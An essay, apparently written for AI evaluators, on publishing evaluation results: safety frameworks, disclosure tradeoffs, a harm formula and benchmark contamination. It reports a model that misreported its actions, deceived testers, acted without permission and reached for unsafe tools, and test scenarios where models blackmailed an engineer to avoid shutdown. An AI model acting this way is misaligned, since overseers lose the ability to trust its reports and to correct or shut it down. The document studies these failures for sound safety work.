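Developers would be more likely to act on published findings if they had committed to specific responses. Many have published safety frameworks, such as the responsible scaling policies described earlier, which set out how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

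A score of 18% reflects the commitments a company has put on paper, not the share of its promises it keeps or the share of the risk it controls. The researchers acknowledge that a company's practice may differ and that scoring involves judgment. They also set a demanding standard, since the older industries have had decades to develop theirs. But most developers could evidently commit to much more than they do, because a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

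If a published test is meant to trigger a safeguard, the wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem than their total scores. No company scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final say. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its framework.

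In the invented biology test, a published result of 60 refusals on the 200 reworded questions obliges the developer to delay release if it has promised to do so for any result below 180. If it has promised only to "consider additional mitigations as appropriate", no result can show that it broke its promise, and it is free to carry on however good the evaluation is.

Laws are beginning to change this, though perhaps not always for the better. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that could be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to make them vague, unless the law or a regulator specifies what they must contain.

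By July 2026, five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. But Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. It also urged Anthropic to return to its earlier commitments on pausing. The timing suggests that the deadlines got companies to write more, but the new documents still leave them a lot of discretion.

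Developers also publish their test results, but readers often cannot tell how those results led to a decision. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in 2025 that companies' evaluation reports mostly do not support their claims that their models lack dangerous abilities. OpenAI ran four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting on its o3 model. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI said o3 was close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but was not yet able to. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI never explained why, or what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind gave six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human comparison to show whether a score was high or low.

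He also thought the companies were underestimating their models by failing to bring out their full abilities. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skill. When it later let the model make several attempts, as a real user could, the score rose to about 0.72. Anthropic measured one of its models at 0.21 on part of another research test, although METR had previously got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable.

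Stein-Perlman did not expect companies' results to have much effect on their safeguards or their decisions about training and release. His evidence that companies explain their results poorly is stronger than his evidence that the results have little effect. A company can make a reasonable decision and explain it badly, and test results did lead Anthropic to add its ASL-3 safeguards. The reports he criticized are also from 2025. A developer could easily address his complaint by writing down, next to each score, what it took the score to mean and what score would have changed its decision.

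These reports did at least give him something to criticize. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They chose these three models because the documentation for them was among the most detailed available. They think such reports help build public trust and let third parties review the methods. That can improve safety by improving the science, even if the companies' next decisions stay the same.

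### OpenAI stopped a release over results nobody else had seen

Evaluations can stop the release of a valuable product. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026, but scrapped the release after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

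In the tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), The News International's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe both internally and when it ships a model to users.

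OpenAI made this decision because of results that were not public at the time. Journalists learned of the problems only afterwards, so customers and regulators could not have pressed the company to act on them. OpenAI's staff had the results before the release date, and the company had the power to cancel the release. It also had some experience making tests binding. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. After the incident involving Hugging Face, it paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer while it raised its safety and security requirements.

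Public scrutiny may still have helped indirectly. OpenAI publishes system cards with its major models, including the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), so it could expect to have to explain any serious failings in a model it released. Nobody outside the company can say how much this mattered. Outsiders also can't know how often similar results fail to stop a release, because companies have little reason to announce that.

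The case gives anyone building a public tool a reason to send results, before a release, to the person who can stop it. They can publish the results afterward. An evaluator who tests only released models has to persuade a company to withdraw or repair something customers already use, which is usually much harder than persuading it to wait.

### Restaurants, surgeons and face recognition

Researchers in other fields have been studying the effects of published scores for longer. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card to display in the window, with an A for an inspection score of at least 90 out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card and others left it voluntary, and they adopted the system at different times. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used these differences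 to estimate the cards' effect. They found that inspection scores rose and restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene. They also compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

The health result has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the state's largest salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before the cards were introduced, and that illness fell as the outbreak ended. The same method showed the same apparent benefit in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. Restaurants may well have become cleaner, but higher inspection scores are weak evidence that fewer people got sick. Inspectors may also have become more generous to restaurants just below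 a grade boundary.

Hospital report cards did more damage. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used the records of elderly heart patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in these states with changes elsewhere. After the report cards appeared, bypass operations shifted towards healthier patients. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest patients. The paper concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

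For example, suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, who each have a 2% chance of dying, and ten very sick ones, who each have a 20% chance. On average, 3.8 of the 100 die. If she turns away the very sick patients, her published death rate falls from 3.8% to 2%. But if those ten would each have a 40% chance of dying without surgery, four of them die on average instead of two. New York and Pennsylvania adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can notice risks that the adjustment misses.

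An early audit of AI products had a better result. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers told the companies before publishing and then named them. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the products six months after *Gender Shades* was published, along with two from companies the first audit had not covered. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

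| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit improved a lot, while Amazon and Kairos, which it had not covered, were still making the kind of mistake it had publicized. This suggests that naming a company matters more than publicizing a problem in general. It is not proof, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos beforehand and the three named companies may already have been planning updates. They could also have tuned their products to the test, since both audits used the same photographs.

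### The conditions that seem to matter

The face-recognition companies had an easy choice because fixing the problem also made their products more accurate. Fixing some AI safety problems also improves the product, since a customer who wants an agent to follow instructions will also want it to report its actions honestly. But removing a dangerous skill in biology or hacking may make the model less useful to legitimate scientists and security teams. Evaluators should expect less voluntary action on such findings and should look for someone who can require companies to act.

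Restaurant hygiene cards reached customers at the door, while they were deciding where to eat and could easily go somewhere else. The buyer of an AI model may choose once a year, from a few products, and may never open a model report. A tool for buyers therefore needs to reach them when they are choosing, with results for every product they are considering. It also needs to cover harms that buyers care about. Diners who pick a dirty restaurant risk getting sick themselves, but a company that licenses a model with weak biological safeguards will probably not be the victim of an attack.

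The surgeons improved their scores by choosing their patients, and AI developers could improve theirs by choosing which requests their models answer. Suppose the developer in the invented biology test makes its model refuse almost anything that mentions a virus. The model refuses all 200 test questions, which looks like a perfect safeguard, but it also refuses 500 of 1,000 harmless questions from medical students. An evaluator can show this by publishing both rates together. Changing some of the test questions each time would also make it harder for developers to fix only the examples they have seen.

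Raji and Buolamwini could show improvement only because they went back and tested again. Established industries often build this kind of checking into their oversight. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommended formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. An evaluator without legal powers can still copy part of this. Before publishing, it can agree with the developer on a date for a second test and set aside the money to run it.

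## Estimate how much each item would help people who want to cause harm

An evaluator who publishes a weakness to get it fixed also tells people who might exploit it. This tradeoff differs from item to item, so a report's overall score may be safe to publish when the transcripts in its appendix are not. Before publishing, the evaluator needs to estimate roughly how much each layer of audit data would help people fix weaknesses and how much it would help people exploit them.

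Security experts have long disagreed about whether disclosure usually helps attackers or defenders more. Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system gets safer when outsiders can examine it and report its flaws. The World War II slogan "loose lips sink ships" expresses the opposite view. In 2004, the American law professor Peter Swire proposed a model of when each view is right.

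### Swire's four cases

According to Cybersecurity Wiki's synopsis of his article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire rated a disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers if it reveals a weakness they would otherwise have missed. It helps defenders if it teaches them how to fix the weakness or alerts more of them to it. The table shows the four combinations, with hypothetical examples from AI evaluation.

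| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers a little | Public domain: a model can explain the contents of a standard textbook | Open source: a bug in the grading code inflates every model's score |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military and intelligence: the signs of misuse that a developer's monitoring system looks for | Information sharing: an unfixed weakness that affects several developers' safeguards |

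The grading bug should be public, and the monitoring signs should stay secret. Publishing the textbook result makes little difference to security. The weakness shared by several developers is the hard case, because defenders need to tell each other about it without telling attackers.

Swire concluded that secrecy works best in an organization like an army, which can identify its own defenders and order them to act. Disclosure is more useful when defense depends on many outsiders whom nobody can command or contact privately. By this reasoning, an evaluator has a good case for keeping a weakness secret if the model runs only on its developer's servers, since the evaluator can tell that one company and the company can fix it. If thousands of businesses have downloaded the model and run it themselves, the evaluator can't warn them all without attackers finding out too.

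### Secrecy fails when attackers can keep trying

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft of Swire's theory, compares a secret defense to a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may fall in once, but anyone who escapes or watches someone else fall in will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and how easily they can share what they learn.

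Swire imagined a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. A hacker with only one copy would probably freeze it, but one with many copies can keep trying routes until one works, then post that route online for everyone else.

People can also test an AI model's safeguards repeatedly with little effort. Suppose each attempt to get past them has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. Someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), so keeping quiet about the weakness offers little protection. If the developer closes the account after five suspicious attempts, the chance falls to about 5%, though this works less well if people can easily open new accounts. Swire had this kind of measure in mind when he advised designers to recreate the conditions of a first attack.

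Swire made an exception for surveillance. Burglars may never notice a hidden camera, so they can break in repeatedly without learning where it is. Similarly, a user may not know that a monitoring system has flagged a conversation for review, but can see when a model refuses a request. An evaluator therefore usually gives away less by publishing how often a model refuses than by publishing what the monitoring system flags.

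A critic on the Full Disclosure mailing list called the physical analogies in Swire's paper worthless because computer security is so different. An evaluator can check directly how many attempts a developer allows and what an attacker sees after each one, so the analogies are unnecessary.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's more detailed framework

In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also used arguments from that field, such as that malicious people could easily build their own model. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether arguments about software flaws also hold for AI research. They divided Swire's two effects into smaller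 factors, which an evaluator can apply to a single test result.

Publishing an item does less harm if attackers would have it anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by getting it from another attacker. Many attackers probably already know about a safeguard weakness that evaluators found in ten minutes with an obvious approach, but few are likely to know about one that took a specialist team two months to find.

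Evaluators can easily overestimate what attackers know. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, collected advice on information hazards, including a warning that something may not be widely known even if anyone could look it up or it seems obvious to an expert. For years, for example, people could have poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, but cases came all at once after the idea got publicity.

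How much an item helps attackers also depends on whether they would see and understand it and how much else they would need to act on it, which are factors that Shevlane and Dafoe consider. Someone with a complete working method needs almost nothing else, while someone with a general finding might still need a laboratory and years of training. Defensive information can help attackers too, since a description of a detection system may show them how to avoid it. Clear presentation can also help them, because a dashboard that makes a finding clear to hospital managers makes it clear to everyone else.

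The same factors affect how much a warning helps defenders. It helps little if they already know about the problem, which is likely when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. It helps more when a system has many hidden weaknesses and the evaluator has found one that defenders would have missed. The benefit also grows with the number of people who would start working on a solution.

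Publishing a weakness helps defenders only if a solution exists. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish weaknesses that a superficial change can remove from those that are fundamental to the system. If defenders can't remove a weakness, they may still be able to detect attacks, but this helps only if they can then stop or deter the attacker.

Spreading a solution can also be expensive. A company can repair its website for every visitor at once, but locks have to be changed by hand. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete solution was to replace the master-key system, which would have meant changing locks in buildings all over the world.

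Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to resemble the locks more often than the website, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. They cited criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Software might detect the fake, but it could require monitoring everyone's calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

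This conclusion does not apply to every evaluation result. A developer can often repair a safeguard for all users of a hosted model at once, as it would repair a website. The finding that models can imitate voices well enough to fool relatives is closer to the telephone case. When both kinds of result appear in the same report, the evaluator should assess them separately.

### People with moderate skills gain the most

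Shevlane and Dafoe say that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply the information but not enough to discover it. A leading expert may not need the publication, and a complete novice may be unable to use it. The table gives invented chances of success for three readers of the same technical appendix.

| Reader | Without the appendix | With the appendix | Rise, in percentage points |
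|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Trained person with little experience | 1% | 6% | 5 |
| Leading expert | 60% | 61% | 1 |

If 100 novices, ten trained people and two experts, all intending harm, read the appendix, the expected number of extra successes is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.62. The ten trained people account for about 80% of that total. An evaluator who considered only hostile governments, because they are the most capable attackers, would miss most of the danger.

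Who is in the zone depends on what the evaluator publishes. Ready-made code extends the zone to people with very little skill, because they can run the code without understanding it. Even experts are in the zone if the evaluator publishes a scientific insight that only a handful of people could have had. In audit data, a complete successful transcript would probably help less skilled readers most, while a new way to elicit a model's abilities might also help skilled ones. Readers can now ask an AI model to explain a technical appendix, so some people who were novices a few years ago are probably in the zone today.

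### The excuse that someone else will publish

Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They also advise leaving other researchers' likely publications out of the estimate of counterfactual possession, which is the chance that attackers would get the information anyway. Otherwise, an evaluator could justify publishing a dangerous finding on the grounds that a rival will soon publish it. If ten evaluators found the same weakness and reasoned this way, all ten would publish, although attackers might have learned nothing if all ten had waited.

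They also reject the related argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. This seems too strict when the same information is already public. An evaluator cannot withdraw other people's work, and an attacker who has read it gains little from reading it again. A reasonable compromise is to take into account what attackers already have, or could find without researchers' help, and ignore what other evaluators might publish later. The advice collected by Nonlinear allows a rare exception for someone who knows that others are about to disclose the information.

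### A formula for the change in expected harm

A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Swire on Disclosure*, described Swire's model as "semi-mathematical", since it ranks factors as high or low without giving them numbers. Numbers make it easier to see which assumption a decision depends on. A simple version is:

change in expected harm = N(1 − c)qH − D

N is the number of people with harmful intentions who would read the item and could use it. The chance that each of them has the information anyway is c. For someone who doesn't have it, q is how much the item raises their chance of successfully causing harm. H is the harm from each success, and D is the harm that defenders prevent because the item is published. A positive result means publishing is expected to cause more harm than it prevents.

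The four cases below use invented numbers. H is 10 in all of them, and one unit of harm could be $1 million of damage.

| Item | N | c | q | Harm added | Harm averted (D) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed safeguard weakness | 40 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Same weakness after a fix | 40 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Overall score | 400 | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.5 | −0.46 |
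| Test software | 200 | 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.8 | Unknown | 0.8 − D |

Forty people could use the unfixed weakness, but half of them already know about it, which leaves 20. Publication raises each person's chance of success by two percentage points, so the evaluator should expect 0.4 extra successes. At 10 units of harm per success, that adds 4 units. Publication also helps defenders avert 1 unit, so the net effect is 3 more units of harm.

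Once the developer has fixed the weakness, the method rarely works and the added harm falls to 0.2 units. Publication still averts 1 unit of harm because other developers can check their own safeguards for the same problem. This is the basic reason to give a developer time to fix a weakness before the method is published.

Far more people could read an overall score, but most already know roughly what the model can do because they have used it. The score also contains no instructions. Even a modest benefit from publishing it, such as helping hospitals avoid a badly protected product, outweighs the harm.

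Whether to release the test software depends on who would use it. Some people might use it to search for weaknesses they could exploit, though most of them already have similar tools. Releasing it adds 0.8 units of harm, so release is worthwhile only if D is greater than 0.8. D could be several units if outside scientists would use the software to find and report weaknesses in dozens of models, but it is close to zero if the developer already has a copy and nobody else would run it. Before deciding, the builder could ask ten likely users what they would test and who they would tell about the results.

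Evaluators who want to publish may set D too high. Like the earlier estimate of a tool's chance of success, D should exclude fixes that would have happened anyway and account for the chance that nobody acts. A D of 1 could mean a 10% chance of averting 10 units. The Belfer Center's count of company responses is a reason to be cautious about assuming much more than that.

The excuse that others will publish anyway can reverse the result on its own. If the evaluator with the unfixed weakness raises c from 0.5 to 0.9 because rivals will probably publish, the added harm falls from 4 to 0.8 and the net change falls from +3 to −0.2, so a dangerous publication appears safe.

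The formula covers only security. Shevlane and Dafoe left out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and economic growth, and advised readers to weigh them separately. They also recommended comparing several ways of disclosing the same information. An evaluator could run the calculation for the full transcripts, a summary and a private report to the developer, and choose the one with the best result.

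### What attackers did with published software flaws

Researchers have studied attacks on software for years, but no comparable data exists for AI safeguards. In 2012 researchers searched download records from 11 million computers for malicious programs that had used software flaws before anyone disclosed them. They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had known attackers were using before disclosure. The attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks using these flaws increased by up to 100,000 times.

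So a few attackers had the information long before publication, and many more seem to have acquired it or started using it afterward. An evaluator who finds evidence that one criminal group knows a weakness should not set c to 1 for everybody. The study looked only at flaws that attackers had already found, so it can't show how often attackers find flaws before publication.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares full disclosure, where the person who finds a software flaw tells everyone immediately, with limited disclosure, where they tell the software's maker or security companies first. In 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, full disclosure made attacks start earlier and spread to more targets, but the total number of attacks was about the same.

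The two researchers explained in the LSE Business Review that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They inferred that defenders had responded faster, which made the attacks less effective. They did not think their results proved that limited disclosure was better. But the harm may differ even if the number of attacks is the same. Organizations that are slow to protect themselves probably suffer more when attacks come early, and the researchers warned that weaker or poorer groups may bear more of the harm. The effect of full disclosure was also greater when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security teams.

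The firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published security flaws in 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker counted slightly fewer, but still more than twice the 48,150 it counted in all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, reported that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI.

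Attacks have not grown nearly as fast. VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its catalog of exploited flaws, about 1.4% of the number published over the same period. This ratio was 2.7% in the second half of 2023, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). Attackers exploited about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, similar to the figures for 2024 and 2025. Flaws that researchers found with AI do not seem unusually dangerous either, since attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061.

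The 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will use a newly published flaw, because the catalog's new entries include older flaws that attackers have only recently started to use, and evidence of an attack can take months or years to emerge. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, deliberately does not divide one count by the other. More organizations can now give flaws official numbers, which increases the count of published flaws even if attackers' behavior stays the same. The falling ratio is therefore weak evidence that publication has become safer.

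The 1.4% figure also isn't an estimate of q, because it measures how often anyone attacks, while q is how much a publication improves one person's chance of success. It does suggest that attackers ignore most of what they could read. Even working code often goes unused. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,000 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for over 10,000 of the flaws numbered in 2025. Many of the AI-generated ones were broken or fake, and by the end of the year attackers had used only 1% of that year's flaws.

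When attackers do want to use a flaw, they move quickly. Garrity found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, and that 23% of the exploited flaws showed evidence of an attack on or before the day of publication. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reported that the security company Rapid7 found a much shorter delay for serious flaws, three days on average. Rapid7 tracked only 43 newly exploited serious flaws that quarter, while VulnCheck included hundreds, some of them much older.

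Published code appears to shorten the delay further. Cornelißen reports that CrowdStrike, another security company, observed that 88% of attacks with a publicly available demonstration began within 48 hours of the demonstration's publication. An evaluator can't assume that a finding is safe just because attackers ignore most findings. It would be better to ask whether this one gives them something they want, in a form they can use immediately.

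A fix can also reveal the weakness it removes. According to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, Google's threat researchers suggested that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare a program's old and new versions than to search for an unknown flaw. Anyone who hasn't installed the update is then more exposed than before. In the second worked case, q fell to 0.001 because the fix had reached nearly everyone. Such wide coverage is plausible for a model on the developer's own servers, but much less so for one people have downloaded. The evaluator also needs to test the repaired safeguard, since the developer may have blocked only the exact example in the report and left close variants working.

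Since 26 October 2026, the maintainers of curl, an open-source program for transferring data, have handled minor and moderate flaws in public, where more people can help assess and fix them. They take private reports only for serious flaws. Over 90% of the reports they had received in recent years were below the serious level, so they can do most of the work in public.

### Biology may have no fix

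Publishing software flaws often helps defenders because software is easy to repair. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that none of this may be true of a virus. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine after decades of work. Research showing how to make such a virus could help an attacker without giving defenders anything useful in time. The case for publication is stronger when scientists could develop an effective treatment reasonably quickly.

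Knowing how an attack works may not help with defense. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a uranium centrifuge, whose design helps someone make a bomb but not build a better bunker. Defenders against a pandemic can improve ventilation, stockpile masks and monitor for outbreaks without knowing how someone might create a particular virus. An evaluator can support that work by reporting the general level of risk.

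A biology evaluation can reveal some dangers that the developer can fix and others that it can't. Suppose a tester gets past a model's safeguards and the model provides hazardous instructions. The developer may be able to block the method the tester used, after which describing that method does little harm. But the instructions remain dangerous because a reader no longer needs the model to get them. Publishing the full transcript after the fix would therefore be a mistake, even if waiting a few months had made the method safe to discuss. This difference is one reason to treat biology separately, as the Frontier Model Forum does in its reporting tiers.

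Information can also become more dangerous after publication. Scientists recreated horsepox, an extinct virus, by building its DNA from a published sequence and growing the virus in a laboratory. Without the techniques to do this, the sequence would have been far less useful. An evaluator who estimates q for a biological finding should consider what readers will be able to do with it in five or ten years, since nobody can reliably withdraw published information.

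### Extreme harms and poor estimates of q

A small chance of catastrophe can outweigh everything else in the formula. Suppose five people could use a hazardous transcript, each has a 20% chance of getting the information anyway, and having it raises each person's chance of success by 0.001. Publication then adds only 0.004 expected successes, but if each success would cause 100,000 units of harm, that is 400 units of expected harm. A 1-unit benefit from better purchasing decisions, which looked large in the other cases, makes no practical difference here.

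A larger potential harm makes misuse worse, but, as Shevlane and Dafoe note, it also makes prevention more valuable. Evaluators who counted only the first effect would reject almost any publication about biology. If H in the overall-score case rises from 10 to 10,000, the added harm rises from 0.04 to 40, and even a single percentage looks too dangerous to print. But if the score leads a developer to strengthen its safeguards against the same catastrophe, D might also grow a thousandfold, to 500, and the net change would be −460. Evaluators should therefore check whether the defenders they have in mind could prevent the extreme harm itself. A developer with a weak safeguard might be able to, while a hospital that only buys a different product probably couldn't.

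Evidence about q is poor even for models, which researchers have studied far more than the effects of reading a report. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of how much models increase people's ability to cause harm, including studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found samples that were too small, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. Such studies also use safe substitutes for dangerous tasks, and performance on the substitutes may be a poor predictor of performance on the real tasks.

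Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift by dividing the performance of people who have the model by that of people who don't. An evaluator can't put this ratio into the formula, because q is the difference between the two groups' success rates. A fivefold improvement could mean a rise from 10% to 50%, which gives a q of 0.4, or from 0.01% to 0.05%, which gives a q of 0.0004. If people without the model never succeed, the ratio is infinite even when people with it rarely succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people a new ability.

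The values of q that matter may be too small to measure. In the unfixed-weakness case, publication breaks even at q = 0.005, because 40 × 0.5 × 0.005 × 10 = 1, which equals D.

Suppose an evaluator gives the information to 50 people and none of them succeeds at the test task. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, which is twelve times the break-even value of 0.005. Even if nobody could succeed without the information, the evaluator would need about 600 participants, all of whom failed, to rule out a q of 0.005. For the overall score, where the break-even value is 0.00125, the evaluator would need about 2,400.

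Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend choosing the smallest effect that would matter for safety and recruiting enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting it. Researchers who find no significant difference should also test whether the effect is small enough to be safe, because a small study can easily miss a large effect.

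Few evaluators can run a study of 600 people before each publication. They can still calculate the break-even q and ask specialists whether the true value is likely to be higher or lower, which is easier than estimating it exactly. Publishing the unfixed weakness would be worthwhile only if the estimate of 0.02 were more than four times too high. Publishing the overall score would do more harm than good only if the estimate of 0.0001 were more than twelve times too low. The decision about the test software is much less certain. If D is 1, the break-even value is 0.0025 and the estimate is 0.002, so a small error could reverse the decision. The builder can delay release while gathering better evidence, but can't recall the software once people have copied it.

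## Check whether publication would spoil the test or mislead its readers

Publishing an evaluation can do damage even if no reader intends harm. Evaluators need to reuse a test on the next model, and that model may do well only because its training data included the published questions. Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate score. Either way, people could trust a model more than they should.

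### Published questions end up in training data

Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model may recall an answer instead of working it out, so its score overstates its ability. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident when people copy public test items into websites and datasets that developers later collect.

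*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for contamination in four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers, although none of that text was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with the reference solutions and even a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced only 9%.

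The researchers then marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last. This adjustment is harsh, because a model could have solved some leaked items anyway. But the search counted only complete, word-for-word copies, so it would miss items a model learned in paraphrase. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that contamination also includes more general clues to the right answer. The true effect on ERNIE's score could therefore be smaller or larger than 16.6 points. Still, a buyer choosing by average score would have picked the model that had memorized the most answers.

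Contamination has already left one major test no longer useful: SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described using one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording for some problems. Google's model did so in one case when given only the problem's identification number.

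OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026 and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made the same switch on its public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. OpenAI later reported that the best models' scores on the new test's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that rise is probably real, since models have become far better at programming and OpenAI had found less memorization in the new test than in the old one. Even so, anyone building a dashboard around a public test should expect to replace the test within a year or two.

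### Developers train toward the published measure

A developer that knows what a test looks like can generate thousands of similar problems and train on them, which can raise its model's score even if it uses none of the actual test items.

Training a model on scenarios similar to a safety test can reduce how often it misbehaves on that test. Anthropic had published scenarios in which a model could misbehave to reach its goal, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. For *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), its researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. The model's rate of misbehavior on the test fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons, and to about 1% with more of the same data.

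Training on these scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in a separate automated audit, so a reader who saw only that last figure would wrongly think the problem was almost solved. Kutasov and colleagues warned that such training makes bad behavior harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

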